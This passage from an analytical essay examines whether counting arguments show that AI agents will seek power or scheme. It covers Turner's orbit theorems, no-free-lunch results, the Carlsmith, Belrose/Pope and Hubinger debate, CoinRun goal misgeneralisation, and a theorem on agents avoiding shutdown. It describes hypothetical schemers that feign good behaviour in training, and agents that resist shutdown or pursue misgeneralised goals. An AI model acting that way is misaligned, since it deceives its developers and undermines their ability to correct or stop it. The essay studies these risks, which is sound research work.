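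Results for trained agents are weaker, because an agent can't learn to value a room it never finds. The learning algorithm DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so it never picked up even the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that no choice of weights would have got it out of the first room, so DQN would stay there under every arrangement of the weights. They also consider a better algorithm that can explore the three rooms to the right of the first, where there is a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room, they argue, the key must have had a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then send the agent after the sword. This single permutation guarantees only that at least as many arrangements lead the agent to leave as to stay.

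Turner and Tadepalli list four inventories that such an agent can finish with: nothing, a key, a sword, and both. They also assume that every weight is positive, so holding both items always beats holding just the key. An agent that knew how to get both would therefore leave even if the key were worth far more than the sword. Their guarantee still holds for this agent, because no arrangement of the weights makes it stay. But as the table shows, it leaves because the sword has a positive weight, not because of the swap.

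| Key's weight | Sword's weight | Best inventory | Does the agent have to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | key and sword | yes |
| negative | positive | sword | yes |
| positive | negative | key | no |
| negative | negative | nothing | no |

If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two signs are independent, the agent has to leave in half of cases. If people only give treasure a positive weight, it always has to leave. So how people write rewards can matter more than the permutations, and here it makes leaving more likely.

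Turner and Tadepalli also have to exclude the reward function whose weights are all zero. Rearranging four zeros changes nothing, and an agent that gets no reward tends to stay in the first room because of how training works.

### Rearrangements inside the allowed set

Another way to count weighted sums keeps the original list of screens. Turner and Tadepalli define the "orbit inside" an allowed set as all the permuted versions of a function that also belong to the set. They need this definition for sets that are not closed under permutation, such as the set of weighted sums. Shuffling a weighted sum's rewards across all the screens usually produces a function that gives different rewards to two screens with the same inventory, which no weighted sum does.

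Suppose there are 100 possible final screens. One of the two inside screens shows a key and the other shows nothing. Of the 98 outside screens, one shows a sword, one shows a torch, one shows an amulet, and 95 show nothing. The weights are 4 for the key, 3 for the sword, 2 for the torch and 1 for the amulet.

Shuffling the rewards over all the screens gives about 94 million versions of the reward function. The 4 lands on an inside screen in 2 per cent of them, so the majority for leaving is 49 to 1. If we keep only the versions that are still weighted sums, the 96 screens without an item must all get 0, which leaves 24 versions. The key gets the 4 in six of these, so the majority is 3 to 1. Restricting the count to weighted sums doesn't always shrink the majority, though. With only one empty outside screen instead of 95, the full shuffle gives 2 to 1 and the restricted count still gives 3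 to 1.

A narrower set can remove the majority for leaving. If the programmers always make the key the most valuable item, only six of the 24 versions remain, and staying is optimal in all of them. The theorem then doesn't apply, because every swap that would make the agent leave produces a function outside the set. Restricting the set is still a crude way of using information about what people write, because it counts the remaining functions equally even though a programmer may be ten times as likely to write one as another.

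### Natural goals and short programs

A commenter on one of Turner's forum posts objected that the approach seems to depend on a set of utility functions that is closed under permutation. The commenter said that people tend to write "natural" functions, which are usually continuous and depend on only a few parameters. The commenter expected the basic argument to hold for most natural functions but wasn't sure how far it generalised. Turner agreed that this was a limitation and said he had meant to cover it by listing the ways people might express reward functions among the things his results ignore.

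Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original paper on optimal policies, gave an example in his summary of the work of how knowing people's goals can weaken the counting argument. A robot can go to a local shop that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, tools and more. Any goal that favours the shop has a rearranged version that favours the supermarket, for instance one that values food instead of books. But if we know that the robot's owner likes books and doesn't care much about food, the rearranged version is irrelevant.

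People tend to write simple rewards, but Shah argued that a simplicity prior doesn't easily settle which versions are likely. For any reward function that doesn't favour power, a program can find a suitable permutation and apply it, producing a function that does favour power and is only slightly more complex. This argument is correct, but it guarantees very little.

To see how little, let each program have weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and let a reward function's weight be the total weight of the programs that compute it. Take a permutation that turns every function favouring staying into one favouring leaving, and suppose that it takes c extra bits to tell a program to apply it. Every program for the first function then has a counterpart for the second that is c bits longer. The second function therefore has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the first. The permutation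 never turns two functions into the same one, so we can add up over all the functions that favour staying:

weight of leaving ≥ 2^(−c) × weight of staying

If c is 10, the functions that favour leaving have at least 1/1024 of the weight of those that favour staying. That rules out a negligible probability of leaving, but it is no majority. (It is only a lower bound, so the true share could be much higher.)

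Having many permutations doesn't help much. With n permutations whose results never overlap, we can add n such terms, but the program now has to specify which permutation it uses. Suppose that the instruction to permute costs a bits and that picking one of n permutations costs log₂ n bits more. The total is

n × 2^(−(a + log₂ n)) = 2^(−a)

so the n cancels. With 1,024 permutations and a equal to 10, each permutation costs 20 bits and the bound is still 1/1024. Giving some permutations shorter names makes the others' names longer, and a standard result in coding theory, Kraft's inequality, implies that the sum can never exceed 1. The enormous majority among arbitrary rewards therefore can't become a majority under a simplicity prior by this argument.

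The number of bits needed to specify a permutation also depends on how the reward is written. Swapping two of the four item weights takes few bits to specify, because there are only six pairs. Swapping two particular screens out of a million takes about 40 bits, which corresponds to a factor of 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. Turner originally claimed that the number of bits didn't depend on the environment. He later corrected this, because a program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment, which also takes bits.

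Another commenter used the bound to compare functions that favour power with functions that capture what people want. Suppose the simplest function is 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that captures human wishes, and that making a function favour power adds 15 bits. Then some power-favouring function is 5 bits shorter than the simplest one that captures those wishes, which makes it 32 times as probable. Turner liked the idea but pointed out that the simplest function is probably a constant, which stays the same however you rearrange it. The argument would have to start from the simplest function that favours one option, and nobody has measured these lengths. This comparison is still a better use of the bound than trying to get a majority from it, since what people want may well be very complex.

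### What people and language models write

So far all the functions have been hypothetical. Some evidence about the reward functions that people write supports the commenter who expected natural, low-parameter functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on training self-driving cars. Eight of them described how the reward was designed, and in all eight the designers started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the things it measured until the trained car drove acceptably. This is a small sample from one field, though the paper suggests that the practice is widespread elsewhere.

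Language models now write reward functions too. The most detailed recent comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. They tested six published methods for getting a model to write and improve reward code, giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 descriptions of 21 simulated robotics tasks. In a typical run, the model writes eight candidate rewards, the researchers train a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward using information about how the policies did. Five rounds produce 40 trained policies.

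Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. For a task such as lifting a cube, the terms might reward the robot for reaching the cube, raising it and holding it up. The researchers also measured how far the model's rewards were from the tasks' original rewards, which they hadn't shown the model. They used EPIC, a measure that is unaffected by some differences that never change which policy is optimal. The distance is 0 between two rewards that always rank policies alike and about 0.7 between unrelated rewards.

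| Tasks | Distance of the model's rewards from the supplied reward | Distance of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects) | about 0.2 for three methods, 0.3 for a fourth | 0.65 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 |

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 between the two rewards, and 0.65 to a correlation of about 0.16, so the rewards that the model writes are close to the ones people wrote. This comparison doesn't measure an orbit directly, because its random rewards weren't rearrangements of the supplied reward. But shuffling a reward across all of a robot's positions should make it about as unrelated to the original as a random reward is. A uniform distribution over an orbit would therefore be a very poor model of what Claude Opus 5 writes.

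There are two reasons for caution. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen the supplied rewards in training. The researchers also measured distance only in situations that a competent robot gets into, so their results don't show how similar the rewards are elsewhere.

Rewards that cluster together can still be bad. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the policies produced by the eight candidates ranged from never succeeding to succeeding 89 per cent of the time. Being closer to the supplied reward didn't predict a better score.

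The supplied rewards also don't always capture what people want. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated how natural their behaviour looked. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the supplied reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Because only two researchers rated the videos, their ratings are weak evidence about borderline cases, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

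This bears on Turner and colleagues' reply that designers may find it hard to specify members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The robotics study supports the claim that this is hard, since experienced designers wrote rewards that a robot can satisfy by rocking in place. It doesn't support the idea that their mistakes resemble permutations. The designers rewarded forward speed and similar quantities and left out how the movement should look, rather than swapping the reward for walking with the reward for lying on the floor. The robots' bad behaviour wasn't a way of gaining more options either, although these simulations offer little power to gain.

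### Rewards for carrying on

Written rewards can make power-seeking more or less common, depending on their structure. The five MuJoCo tasks in the study are a useful test because their supplied rewards are short. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer reward forward speed and penalize effort, and Hopper adds a bonus for staying alive. InvertedPendulum gives a reward of 1 for each step in which a pole stays upright. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target, and the reward is the negative of the distance between them.

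Suppose each robot had an off switch and received a reward of 0 for every step after pressing it. A capable agent would leave the switch alone in four of the five tasks, because continuing earns positive reward. In Reacher it would press the switch immediately unless the arm was already at the target, because the reward is negative on the way to the target and only rises to 0 there.

Adding 1 to Reacher's reward at every step would make the arm leave the switch alone, provided the target is close enough. In a task of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best, so a designer has no reason to think about it, even though it would decide whether the agent switched itself off. Five tasks are far too few to estimate how often people's rewards favour staying on, but they suggest that the share may be high. Most tasks people give machines take time, and people usually reward progress.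 An agent that must keep running to finish a delivery has a reason to avoid being switched off before it arrives, and we can see this without permuting its reward function.

However, a reason to keep running is much narrower than a reason to gain power in general. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because that would remove options. A forum commenter answered that an agent whose reward doesn't depend on the vase has no reason to protect it. Turner replied that he meant only that most agents won't break the vase immediately. That may be true of permuted rewards, but a reward that somebody writes for crossing a room will usually have a term for reaching the other side, perhaps one for effort, and none for vases. If the shortest path goes through the vase, the agent breaks it. The same goes for money, computers or any other resource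 that doesn't help with the task, so in these cases the simplicity of written rewards lowers the share that favours keeping options open.

How designers check a reward also matters. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers make sure a reward works in the training situations they have in mind. The paper proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and be careful in situations the designer didn't foresee. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with people's preferences, but warns that it can mislead if the stated preferences aren't what people really believe.

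Checks like these remove some members of an orbit and leave others. A programmer who watches an agent sit in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge for 1,000 steps will rewrite the reward, so that failure should be rare among the rewards people end up using. But if the agent trained only in rooms with keys and swords, nobody has checked the reward's weight on torches. An observer might then have no idea whether the agent will seek or avoid torches, and could reasonably consider both equally likely.

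In practice, though, a programmer who never thought about torches probably didn't write a term for them, in which case their weight is exactly zero and the agent is indifferent to having one. The orbit count leaves out reward functions that make two options equally good, but a short reward function makes the agent indifferent to almost everything the programmer didn't mention.

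## No-free-lunch theorems and neural networks: earlier disputes about counting functions

Long before anyone applied the idea to goals, people argued about whether to count every function equally. In the late 1990s the argument concerned search algorithms, which look for the best point of a function, such as the cheapest of many possible factory schedules. A search algorithm tries a point, learns its value, and uses the results so far to pick the next point. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every such algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible functions, so one that does better than average on some functions must do worse than average on others.

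### Three boxes

Suppose three boxes in a row contain the numbers 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Someone may open two of them and wants to find the 10. The table shows three ways to search. In the third, she opens the left box, then the right one if she found a 5 and the middle one otherwise.

| Left | Middle | Right | Left, then middle | Left, then right | Left, then depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
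| 10 | 5 | 0 | found | found | found |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | found | found | found |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | found | missed | missed |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | found | missed | found |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | missed | found | found |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | missed | found | missed |

Each method finds the 10 in four of the six versions. Responding to what is in the first box gives the third method no advantage because, as *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains, even if you know which values remain, every arrangement of them over the untested points is equally likely. After a 5 on the left, the 10 is as likely to be in the middle as on the right.

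The theorem covers only algorithms that never try the same point twice. Someone who forgets and opens the left box twice finds the 10 in only two versions. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem does not hold for real search algorithms that revisit points.

Wolpert and Macready averaged over all functions. If each box can hold a 10, a 5 or a 0 regardless of what the others hold, there are 27 functions, including one with a 10 in every box. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened their result in 2001 by proving that all non-repeating algorithms do equally well on average over a set of functions, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The six versions in the table form such a set.

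### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets of functions that are closed under permutation. The 27 functions from three points to three values form ten orbits, and a closed set must contain all of an orbit or none of it. This gives 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 nonempty closed sets among more than 134 million nonempty sets, or about one in 131,000. The share shrinks very quickly as problems grow, and is about 4 × 10^−75 for functions that give a yes or no at each of eight points.

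It is odd to argue that the theorem matters little because few sets of functions are closed under permutation, since this treats every set as equally likely to be the one people care about. Igel and Toussaint recognize this problem and ask whether the few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. They answer that in most real problems some points are neighbours, and values rarely jump as far as possible between them.

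A set of functions is not closed under permutation if its functions never jump between neighbouring points by as much as the largest difference between any two values of a function in the set. Rearranging the function with that largest difference, so that the two points become neighbours, gives a function that breaks the limit and so lies outside the set. For example, if three boxes hold 0, 5 and 10, and neighbouring boxes never differ by more than 5, only the orders (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10) remain. Opening the two end boxes then always finds the 10, while opening the left and middle boxes finds it half the time.

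In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give each function its own probability instead of only including it in a set or excluding it. All non-repeating algorithms then do equally well if and only if functions in the same orbit have equal probability. To see why equality is necessary, suppose three boxes contain (10, 5, 0) with probability 0.3 and (0, 5, 10) with probability 0.1. One person opens them from left to right, another from right to left, and each wins a prize for seeing 10, then 5, then 0. The first wins with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1. Any inequality within an orbit allows a similar contest.

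Because the weights across orbits can be anything, the no-free-lunch result holds under exactly the exchangeable distributions. An orbit-majority claim covers the same family, as the Pac-Man example showed. Optimisation researchers stated this condition openly. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) calls these distributions "block-uniform" and says that several people proved the result independently.

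### True theorems about unstructured problems

The usual conclusion is that the theorems are true but have little bearing on the problems people want to solve. The standard reasoning, given in the 2019 paper, is that the theorems don't apply if you can show, or are willing to assume, that some functions in an orbit interest you and others don't. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, proved that they also don't apply if the functions all have sufficiently short descriptions, or if their probabilities come from a simplicity prior. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) lists all 16,777,216 yes-or-no functions on the 24 orderings of four items, and finds classes on which some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others.

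In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues argue that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards solutions with that kind of structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. On this view, real data are a very unrepresentative sample of all possible data, and neural networks are suited to such data.

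In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert objects that showing that real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't by itself establish anything about which algorithm to use. The boxes show why he is right. Someone who learns that the six versions aren't equally likely can't improve her search until she learns which are more likely. If the 10 is usually in the middle, then opening the two end boxes, which was the best method for smooth functions, becomes the worst. Wolpert's opponents can accept this because they claim to know something about the structure of real problems, but their case then depends on that knowledge, not on the lack of uniformity alone.

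### Counting schemers

Learning from examples has its own no-free-lunch theorem. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that no classifier beats random guessing on new examples if we average over all possible distributions of data. That average uses a uniform prior, which includes cases where the labels follow no pattern. Neural networks do much better than guessing, so the data they are used on must differ from that average. Their success later became central to an argument about whether trained AI systems will scheme.

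A scheming system behaves well in training because doing so serves a longer-term goal of its own, for instance by keeping its developers from changing that goal. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the reasons to expect scheming. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) in a direction that improves its score. Many parameter settings can score well, so the question is which ones training will find.

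Suppose training rewards collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming has to value gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to collect coins for now. In this sense "more" schemers than non-schemers score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

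He doesn't rely on it, since it seems to assume that training picks uniformly among individual models. If you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, he says, knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one won't help you much in guessing where Bob ate. He also imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. An enormous ratio therefore needn't be a big obstacle, though this doesn't show that training would use those steps to avoid schemers.

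Carlsmith is moved by a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good explanation of why training avoids it. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal.

### A network that learns to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for their blog, AI Optimists. They make a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

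One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from questions to answers. The network was trained on 992 questions, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network's answer to each new question would be a random choice from 19,999, so it would get about one in 20,000 right, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

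This forecast applies the no-free-lunch theorem for learning. If all functions that fit the examples are equally likely, the examples don't help us predict the answers to the remaining questions, just as finding a 5 in the left box doesn't help us guess which other box has the 10.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training on the same problem reached 98.5 per cent.

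Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for both arguments, and conclude that people should put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parallel does show that an enormous majority among functions is a poor guide to what training produces. But refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming, so the 0.1 per cent estimate needs separate support. They offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must suddenly behave differently when it sees a chance to escape.

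Carlsmith replied in the comments that they had rejected indifference without offering a replacement. In his example, someone who knows only that one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer might well think any given person is very unlikely to be the culprit, even though nobody designed the town to make murderers at random. He thinks something similar may justify giving scheming a substantial probability when we know very little about what training favours. That seems reasonable for someone who really is ignorant, but nobody needs to reason that way, because the success of neural networks is evidence about what training favours.

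### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that the essay had counted the wrong things, and he counts programs instead. If a computer is fed an endless string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the string begins with a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L), the same weight as in the simplicity prior for Montezuma's Revenge. A program that memorises the training answers needs many more bits than a short rule that fits them, so it gets much less of the total probability. This count therefore predicts that networks generalise.

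Hubinger then counts goals in the same way. Suppose that specifying an aligned goal takes *a* bits. Specifying that a model has some long-term goal takes *l* bits, and specifying which one takes *b* more. Every choice of those *b* bits gives a schemer, so the 2^*b* schemers have a total weight of 2^−*l*, compared with 2^−*a* for the aligned model. If *a* is 30, *l* is 20 and *b* is 15, each schemer has 1/32 of the aligned model's weight, but there are 32,768 schemers, so together they are 1,024 times as likely. If *l* is 40 instead, the aligned model is 1,024 times as likely as all the schemers together.

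The conclusion therefore depends on whether l is smaller than a, and Hubinger accepts that people could dispute this. He claims only that the argument is sound given its assumptions, including that the two kinds of model need the same number of bits for everything except their goals. He would worry less about deception if networks tended to memorise, because he thinks deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

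One of the essay's authors objected that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantive assumption, not indifference, and that neural networks aren't much like random programs. Hubinger said he had assumed only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both are right, because equal odds for bits produce very unequal odds for functions. This is Bertrand's problem with functions and bit strings in place of midpoints and endpoints. We can't infer how gradient descent behaves from either choice.

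A later exchange in the comments was about what counting contributes when the things counted are not equally likely. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but that inference holds only because every ticket has the same chance. A defender of the argument replied that you multiply each count by its probability. That is correct, but the forecast then depends on the probabilities at least as much as on the counts.

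### Counting parameters

A network's parameters are more natural to count than functions, since training changes them directly. Many settings can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. A tiny network that multiplies its input by two parameters, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, can compute three functions. It can leave the input alone, reverse its sign, or always return 0. Of the nine possible settings, five always return 0, two leave the input alone and two reverse its sign. So a uniform distribution over functions gives "always 0" a probability of 1/3, while a uniform distribution over settings gives it 5/9. With ten such parameters, the probability over settings rises to 98 per cent.

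Hubinger said that he would happily count over the parameters of real networks but that nobody understood them well enough. One of the essay's authors agreed that parameters were the better choice, weighted by the distribution engineers use to draw a network's starting values. The author wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference.

Some researchers have tried to measure these volumes. The volume hypothesis holds that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the parameter space than those that don't, so training finds them simply because they are common. Earlier experiments seemed to conflict. Networks with randomly sampled weights that fit the data perfectly generalised poorly, but estimates using methods from molecular physics supported the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting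 the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments had used datasets of different sizes. They estimated how many settings of binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy, and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. So counting parameter settings may be a fair approximation to training when there is plenty of data, at least in the kinds of network they tested.

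That still leaves the volume of schemers in parameter space unknown. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a way to estimate how much of parameter space behaves like a given network. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the probability of drawing a nearly equivalent network at random is about one in 10^360,000,000. This number means little unless it is compared with the probabilities of other behaviours that fit the training data equally well. To make that comparison for scheming, researchers would need a network that schemes.

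Later work has mostly moved away from raw counts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that several goals are consistent with the rewards in training, and that the biases of the learning process determine which generalise. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that a bias towards simplicity could produce misalignment. Human values involve many rules and exceptions, so a network may learn a simpler and possibly dangerous substitute even when the training data specify the right behaviour exactly. Generalising well on addition therefore doesn't guarantee generalising well on values.

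The commenter who defended counting under *counting arguments in ai safety*, posted in May 2026, also suggested considering every way of assigning weights to an enormous network, rather than every goal. The post's author found this a more reasonable starting prior. The commenter gave some numbers, which they admitted were made up, in which training raises the chance of friendliness from almost nothing to about a half, and said that "almost all the work" lies in how training changes the starting distribution. The two sides are therefore much closer than the essay's title suggests.

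### What carries over to reward functions

Staying alive keeps two of the three endings within Pac-Man's reach, just as opening two boxes gives the searcher two of the three numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that it doesn't matter which two boxes she opens, whereas Turner and colleagues compare having two endings within reach with having one.

The main power-seeking theorems compare permuted reward functions within a single environment and don't model training, so the success of neural networks can't refute them. The overfitting example counts only against the further prediction that training will produce a power-seeking goal because most permuted goals are power-seeking.

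Belrose and Pope discuss a possible defence of that forecast. If an AI system had a separate slot for its goal, and the rest of the system pursued whatever the slot contained, it might make sense to treat goals as equally likely even though functions aren't. The reward theorems have this form, because any reward function can go into the same optimal planner. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, since it is wasteful to keep the abilities needed for every possible goal when only one is in use. If they are right, a learned goal is part of how the whole network behaves, and its probability depends on the same biases that make networks generalise.

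Those biases don't necessarily undermine an orbit count. If the tiny network's only inputs are 1 and −1, the function that leaves the input alone and the function that reverses its sign are rearrangements of each other, and two settings produce each function. Counting settings instead of functions changed only the weight given to each orbit, and an orbit-majority claim allows those weights to vary freely.

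With the addition network, by contrast, shuffling the answers among the 100 million questions gives functions in the same orbit as addition. Even a shuffle that keeps the 992 training answers correct typically gets only about one new question in 15,000 right. Networks that learn to add do far better, so training must give addition vastly more weight than nearly all of its rearrangements. Training can therefore weight functions in the same orbit extremely unequally, whereas an orbit count assumes equal weights. This doesn't tell us which goals training would favour, because the functions here represent answers to sums rather than goals.

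## CoinRun: goals learned in training

CoinRun, a simple video game, gives more direct evidence about which goals training favours. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and pits to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers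 rewarded.

### How often the agents miss the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so an agent's success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a script that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. This small advantage may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

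Some of these researchers work for the company that owns the remedy their paper promotes, which gave them a reason to make the standard agent look bad. But other groups reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024).

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents the coin internally. They trained a second network to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. When this network received the game's image, it asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal representation of the image, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without one. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin.

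A low score could also mean that an agent is confused by an unfamiliar level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this by also scoring agents on the unintended goal, in levels where the two goals require different behavior. The unintended goal was not used in training, but the agents were still able to pursue it.

A little variety in the coin's position during training greatly helps agents learn to pursue it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Shah and his co-authors spread the coin over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level. Agents needed more variety in a maze game with cheese near the top right corner. They kept relying on the cheese's location until the researchers had spread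 it over quite a large region.

### Retraining with another seed

If the same training can produce several goals, training many agents is one way to find out how likely each goal is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this with over 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on.

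Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from another result of Langosco and colleagues, who had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Most of the first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained also strongly preferred the gem in a simplified maze, while several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

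The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. The researchers think that agents relying on the green channel went to the green line. When the researchers removed the background textures and had the agents choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

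This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a distribution over rearranged goals, and here the distribution is nearly even. Equal weights are about right because yellow contains as much red as green, so swapping the two barely changes the training task. The textured backgrounds aren't spread evenly over the colour channels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why red and green lines gave such different results with those backgrounds. So the equal weights depend on a symmetry in the training, and our ignorance about the agent wouldn't justify them without it.

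Some rare preferences also arose by chance. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Goals that fit the training data

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end make the same moves, so training doesn't distinguish the two goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) build a theorem on this kind of ambiguity in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They attempt the step from optimal policies to trained ones, which Turner and colleagues had left to future work.

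A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state that the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best available under that function. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the set.

They say that the set for CoinRun contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. It also contains much stranger goals, since a goal in the set can assign any rewards to levels the agent never saw, where the coin is elsewhere. For example, it could give an enormous reward for standing on one particular ledge in such a level.

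### The shutdown theorem

Suppose the trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or go to any of three rooms one step away and stay there. In this model, the agent gets the reward for shutting down only once, because the run then ends, but it gets a room's reward at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 for shutting down is worth 0.9, and a reward of 1 per step in a room is worth 9 in total.

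The first row of the table gives a goal that favours shutdown. Each other row swaps the shutdown reward with the reward for one room.

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 360 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0.9 | 360 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 360 |

The proof works the same way for any nonnegative rewards. Let V be the expected number of times the agent is in a room, with later visits discounted; here V is 10. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be at least V times the room's reward. Since V is greater than 1, the shutdown reward is the larger of the two, unless both are 0. After the swap, staying in the room is worth V times the larger reward, while shutting down gives the smaller reward only once, so the agent carries on.

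Swaps with different rooms put the large reward in different places, so they never produce the same function. Turner and Tadepalli's n-fold theorem then applies, where n is the number of states the agent can return to for ever and for which V exceeds 1. In every orbit, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. In the table's orbit, 18 of the 24 versions favour carrying on and 6 favour shutdown, a ratio of 3 to 1, which is the smallest majority the theorem allows. If the numbers were 40, 5, 1 and 0 instead, carrying on would be optimal in all 24.

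A more patient agent has a larger n. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room counts toward n if the agent can stay there and it is at most 22 steps away. With 0.999, the rate that Langosco and colleagues used, the limit is about 6,900 steps.

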